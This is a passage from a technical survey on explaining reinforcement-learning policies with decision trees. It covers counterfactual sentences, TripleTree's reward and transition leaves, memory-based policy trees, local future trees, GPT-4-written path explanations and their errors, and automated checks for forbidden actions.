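2. In each of them, find the point closest to the current state. A feature that is already within the leaf's limits stays as it is, and any other feature moves to the nearest limit.
3. Divide each change by the range of that feature in the recorded data, so that changes in different units are comparable.
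4. Keep only the points that change the fewest features.
5. From these, choose the one with the shortest straight-line distance.

Under the braking tree, a vehicle at 45 km/h with an obstacle 32 m away accelerates. It would brake if it were 5 km/h faster or if the obstacle were 12 m closer, and either way only one feature changes. If the recorded speeds span 100 km/h and the distances 200 m, dividing each change by its feature's range gives 0.05 for speed and 0.06 for distance. The speed change is smaller, so the explanation is that the vehicle would brake above 50 km/h. But if one extra record widens the range of distances to 300 m, the distance change shrinks to 0.04 and the explanation switches to the obstacle, even though the vehicle's behaviour is the same.

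Step 4 keeps the sentences short, but it can select an unlikely change. It ranks a change in one feature across half its range above a 1% change in each of two features, although the second may be much more likely. If the tree is a surrogate, each sentence can also be used to test the network.

The third sentence needs a different search, because the nearest state with another action may lie in a direction the vehicle didn't go. In the example, the smallest change was in speed, but the vehicle actually crossed a threshold in position. TripleTree therefore looks for the smallest change that lies on the way to the later state. The box between that point and the later state must contain only the new action. Otherwise the vehicle could meet the conditions in the sentence and still take the old action.

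Bewley and Lawry implemented this search only for tasks with two features, so it doesn't yet work for LunarLander. They suggest joining several such sentences with "then" to describe a longer run.

### Expected reward and movement between leaves

Besides an action, each leaf in TripleTree holds the average future reward from its states, the average change in each feature over one step, and the probabilities of moving to other leaves. Readers can then see whether the agent is doing well and where it may go next, which a tree containing only actions doesn't show. Computing these values requires recordings that include the rewards and keep the states in order.

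The splitting rule measures how much a split reduces the variation in the actions, the future reward and the changes of state, divides each reduction by the variation before any split, and adds the three results with chosen weights. A split can therefore be worthwhile even if the agent takes the same action on both sides, for instance if one side usually ends in a crash. The extra information uses up leaves, so with equal weights the road trees predicted actions less accurately than trees fitted only to actions, especially at around 50 to 100 leaves. The difference almost vanished in larger trees.

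TripleTree calculates the probability of moving from one leaf to another by counting visits. If the agent enters leaf A 50 times and 30 of these visits end with a move to leaf B, the probability is 30 / 50 = 0.6. If the probability of moving from B to C is 0.5, the route from A through B to C has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A search algorithm finds the most probable route between two chosen leaves. TripleTree then draws the route as a line that follows the average direction of movement in each leaf.

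These routes may never have occurred in the recordings. Suppose the agent always moves from B to D if it came from A, and moves from B to C only if it came from somewhere else. The route from A to C would still get a probability of 0.3, although the agent never takes it. The search can also miss routes that the agent could take. If it finds no route, Bewley and Lawry treat this as information about what the agent can't reach, but it shows only that no chain of recorded moves leads there.

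The combined views revealed a weakness in the LunarLander agent, the highest-scoring one in the collection it came from. The task is the same from both sides, but the agent predicted more reward when it approached from the left, and it took a straighter route. From the right it swung wider and sometimes missed the landing zone, then lost a lot of reward because it had to move along the ground into position. The map of the side engine suggests a possible cause, which is that the agent tends to fire to the left at an altitude of about 1.

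The agent also controlled its tilt unevenly. When rotated to the left, it returned directly to upright, but from the right it tended to overshoot. A diagram with only actions at its leaves would omit the difference in reward. Since the evidence comes from averages and simulated routes, the natural follow-up is to start the agent from mirrored positions and compare the returns.

### Trees for an agent with memory

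In all these trees, the action depends only on the current state. An agent that can observe only part of the state, as in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), may also need to remember what it saw earlier. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, represent such an agent's policy with a small number of memory states. Each memory state has two trees, one for the action and one for the next memory state.

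One of the paper's examples is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The mouse perceives only the walls around its cell, so several cells look the same to it, and the paper gives cells that look alike the same colour. In the first memory state, the mouse goes left in a yellow cell. When it reaches a green or white cell, it switches to the second memory state, in which it goes right in a yellow cell. A single tree couldn't represent this, because "yellow" would have to lead to two different leaves.

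In another example, a robot can tell only whether it has hit an obstacle or reached the exit. It takes one step south, three steps west and three steps south, then goes east until it arrives. Each action tree is a single leaf with a direction on it, and all the interesting behaviour is in how the memory changes. A reader who saw only the action trees would not know how many steps the robot takes in each direction.

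The trees match the original policies exactly and are usually much smaller than tables. For a rover that must cross a grid without running out of fuel, the tables have 50 rows for actions and 555 for memory changes, and the trees for the memory changes are more than 12 times smaller. In one of the largest tasks, a table with 240,418 rows shrank to trees with 7,927 nodes. That reduction is very useful for a computer, but the trees are still far too large for a person to read.

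Even the rover's small trees weren't enough to explain its behaviour. The rules for its first memory state send it south, east, north to the wall, and then west to the wall. Azeem and colleagues had to work out by hand that the rover is moving in a loop. It returns to its starting corner to refuel and repeats the loop until it reaches a second refuelling station.

### One path, or a tree of likely futures

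The simplest partial view is one path through the tree, such as the one *ReShap* traces in red through its Ms. Pac-Man tree. A single path explains the action in one state, but the next state may lead down a completely different path.

*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows what the agent is likely to do over several steps from one starting state. The method runs the policy in a simulator many times from that state, groups the runs by the agent's first action, and then divides each group by the second. Each node in the resulting tree shows an action, its probability and the expected reward.

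In such a tree, the levels really are steps in time. The same is true of an execution tree, which *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a tree of recorded runs:

| Type of tree | A node is | Going down one level means |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | a test or a final action | answering the next question about the same state |
| Execution tree | a state | one step forward in time |
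| Tree of likely futures | an action and the states that led to it | one step forward in time |

Mern and colleagues tried their method on an agent that decides the order in which cities start vaccinating during an epidemic. The tree showed that the agent tends to start with cities where many people can still catch the disease, rather than the most heavily infected ones. This order gives the vaccine time to work. When they restricted the agent to actions in the tree, its average score over 100 starting situations fell from −149.8 to −152.2, a loss of 1.6%.

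To keep the tree narrow, the program limits the number of branches at each node. It adds branches until the tree's actions are nearly as good as the agent's own choices or it reaches the limit. Runs whose action has no branch join the branch whose action the agent ranks next best. In the vaccine task, the program also stops expanding any node with fewer than 250 of the 2,000 simulated runs. An emergency that occurs in one run out of 100 appears in only about 20 runs, so the tree shows at most the first emergency action.

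The method works best when the task involves little randomness. In a grid task where every move succeeded, following the tree did not reduce performance. When 10% of moves went in a random direction, following it reduced performance by 4.4%, and at 30% the reduction was 8.0%.

### A language model's account of a path

For readers who don't want a diagram, a program can turn a path through the tree into text with a fixed template, but the text lists every test, including the unimportant ones. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead gave the path to the language model GPT-4, along with a description of the task and a few sample explanations. Their agents were an engineer who clears rubble and a medic who treats victims in a simulated building.

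Zhang and colleagues showed 32 people ten situations each. For each situation, participants compared GPT-4's explanation with a template-generated one and with a human-written one, and chose the more helpful of each pair. They significantly preferred GPT-4's text to the template's, and did not prefer the human's text to GPT-4's. The study measured which text people found helpful, not whether they understood the agent. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the agent only "may" have reasoned along the path, since the tree is a surrogate.

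Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) later tested understanding more directly in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. People predicted an agent's future actions more accurately with path-based explanations than with the alternatives, and rated the path-based explanations as helpful for this purpose as a human expert's. However, they had trouble noticing false statements in the text.

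An expert also checked GPT-4's explanations, 20 for each type of situation. When the agents were exploring the building and had a long-term goal, GPT-4 correctly identified the strategy in 18 of the 20 cases but the goal in only 5. The path through the decision tree may not have contained the goal, since it can show that the agent checks for unexplored rooms without showing which room it is heading for.

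*ReSS* (2026), a project on predictions from tables of data, distinguishes three ways in which text can contradict its input. Suppose a vehicle brakes at 48 km/h with an obstacle 15 m ahead:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature that isn't in the input | "It braked because the road was wet." |
| Wrong value | "It braked because it was travelling at 58 km/h." |
| False comparison | "It braked because 15 m is more than 20 m." |

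A program can catch these errors by comparing the text with the state and the path. A sentence such as "It braked to protect a pedestrian" is harder to check, because a path contains conditions and actions but no purposes. The wrong goals in GPT-4's explanations are errors of this kind. Newer language models may make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but they can't get a purpose from the path either.

Leaving something out of the path can mislead a language model too. A path can omit a condition that would have been enough on its own to produce the decision. When the vehicle is fast, for example, the path in the braking tree leaves out a near obstacle. The prompt in the 2023 study suggests that a feature missing from the path may not matter to the agent, so a language model that follows the prompt could write that the vehicle ignored the obstacle.

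If the structure of the policy is available, computing the explanation directly may be more reliable than asking a language model for it. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) did this for behaviour trees, a different type of diagram that organises a robot's tasks. Its method was more accurate than the language models tested in the paper, and orders of magnitude faster.

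*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) proposes a way to test language models before anyone relies on their explanations. A model checker, a program that analyses a mathematical model of the task, determines facts such as whether an action is safe or optimal. The test compares the language model's answers with these facts. It could expose a false claim that braking was the only safe action, an error nobody could detect from the path alone.

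### Dangers outside the view

A partial view covers only one state or region, so it may miss a dangerous branch elsewhere in the tree. A reader who studied a hundred different paths through the 450-leaf LunarLander tree would still have 350 leaves unread. A projection includes all the leaves, but averaging may hide a dangerous action.

When a tree is too large to check by hand, a computer can search every leaf for forbidden actions, as a reader can in the braking tree. For each leaf with the forbidden action, the program compares the leaf's limits with the range of states in which the action is forbidden, one feature at a time. If they overlap on every feature, the tree breaks the rule in every state in the overlap. A tree with 1,024 leaves and eight features needs at most 8,192 comparisons, which takes a fraction of a second.

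With many features, the counterexample could be a state that can't occur, such as a lander with its legs on the ground at a great height. To rule this out, the program needs a model of the task that shows which states the agent can reach, just as it needs one to check for collisions. The amount of computation then depends on the number of possible states as well as on the size of the tree.

A check covers only the requirements someone thought of. Before seeing the maps, few people would have written a rule that the lander must approach equally well from both sides. Passing a check also doesn't explain how the agent succeeds. The method that produced the rover's policy guarantees that the rover reaches its target with probability 1, but people still had to discover that it drives in circles on the way.

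A failed check on a surrogate tree can be more informative than a passed one, which proves nothing about the network. The failure gives a counterexample state in which to test the network.
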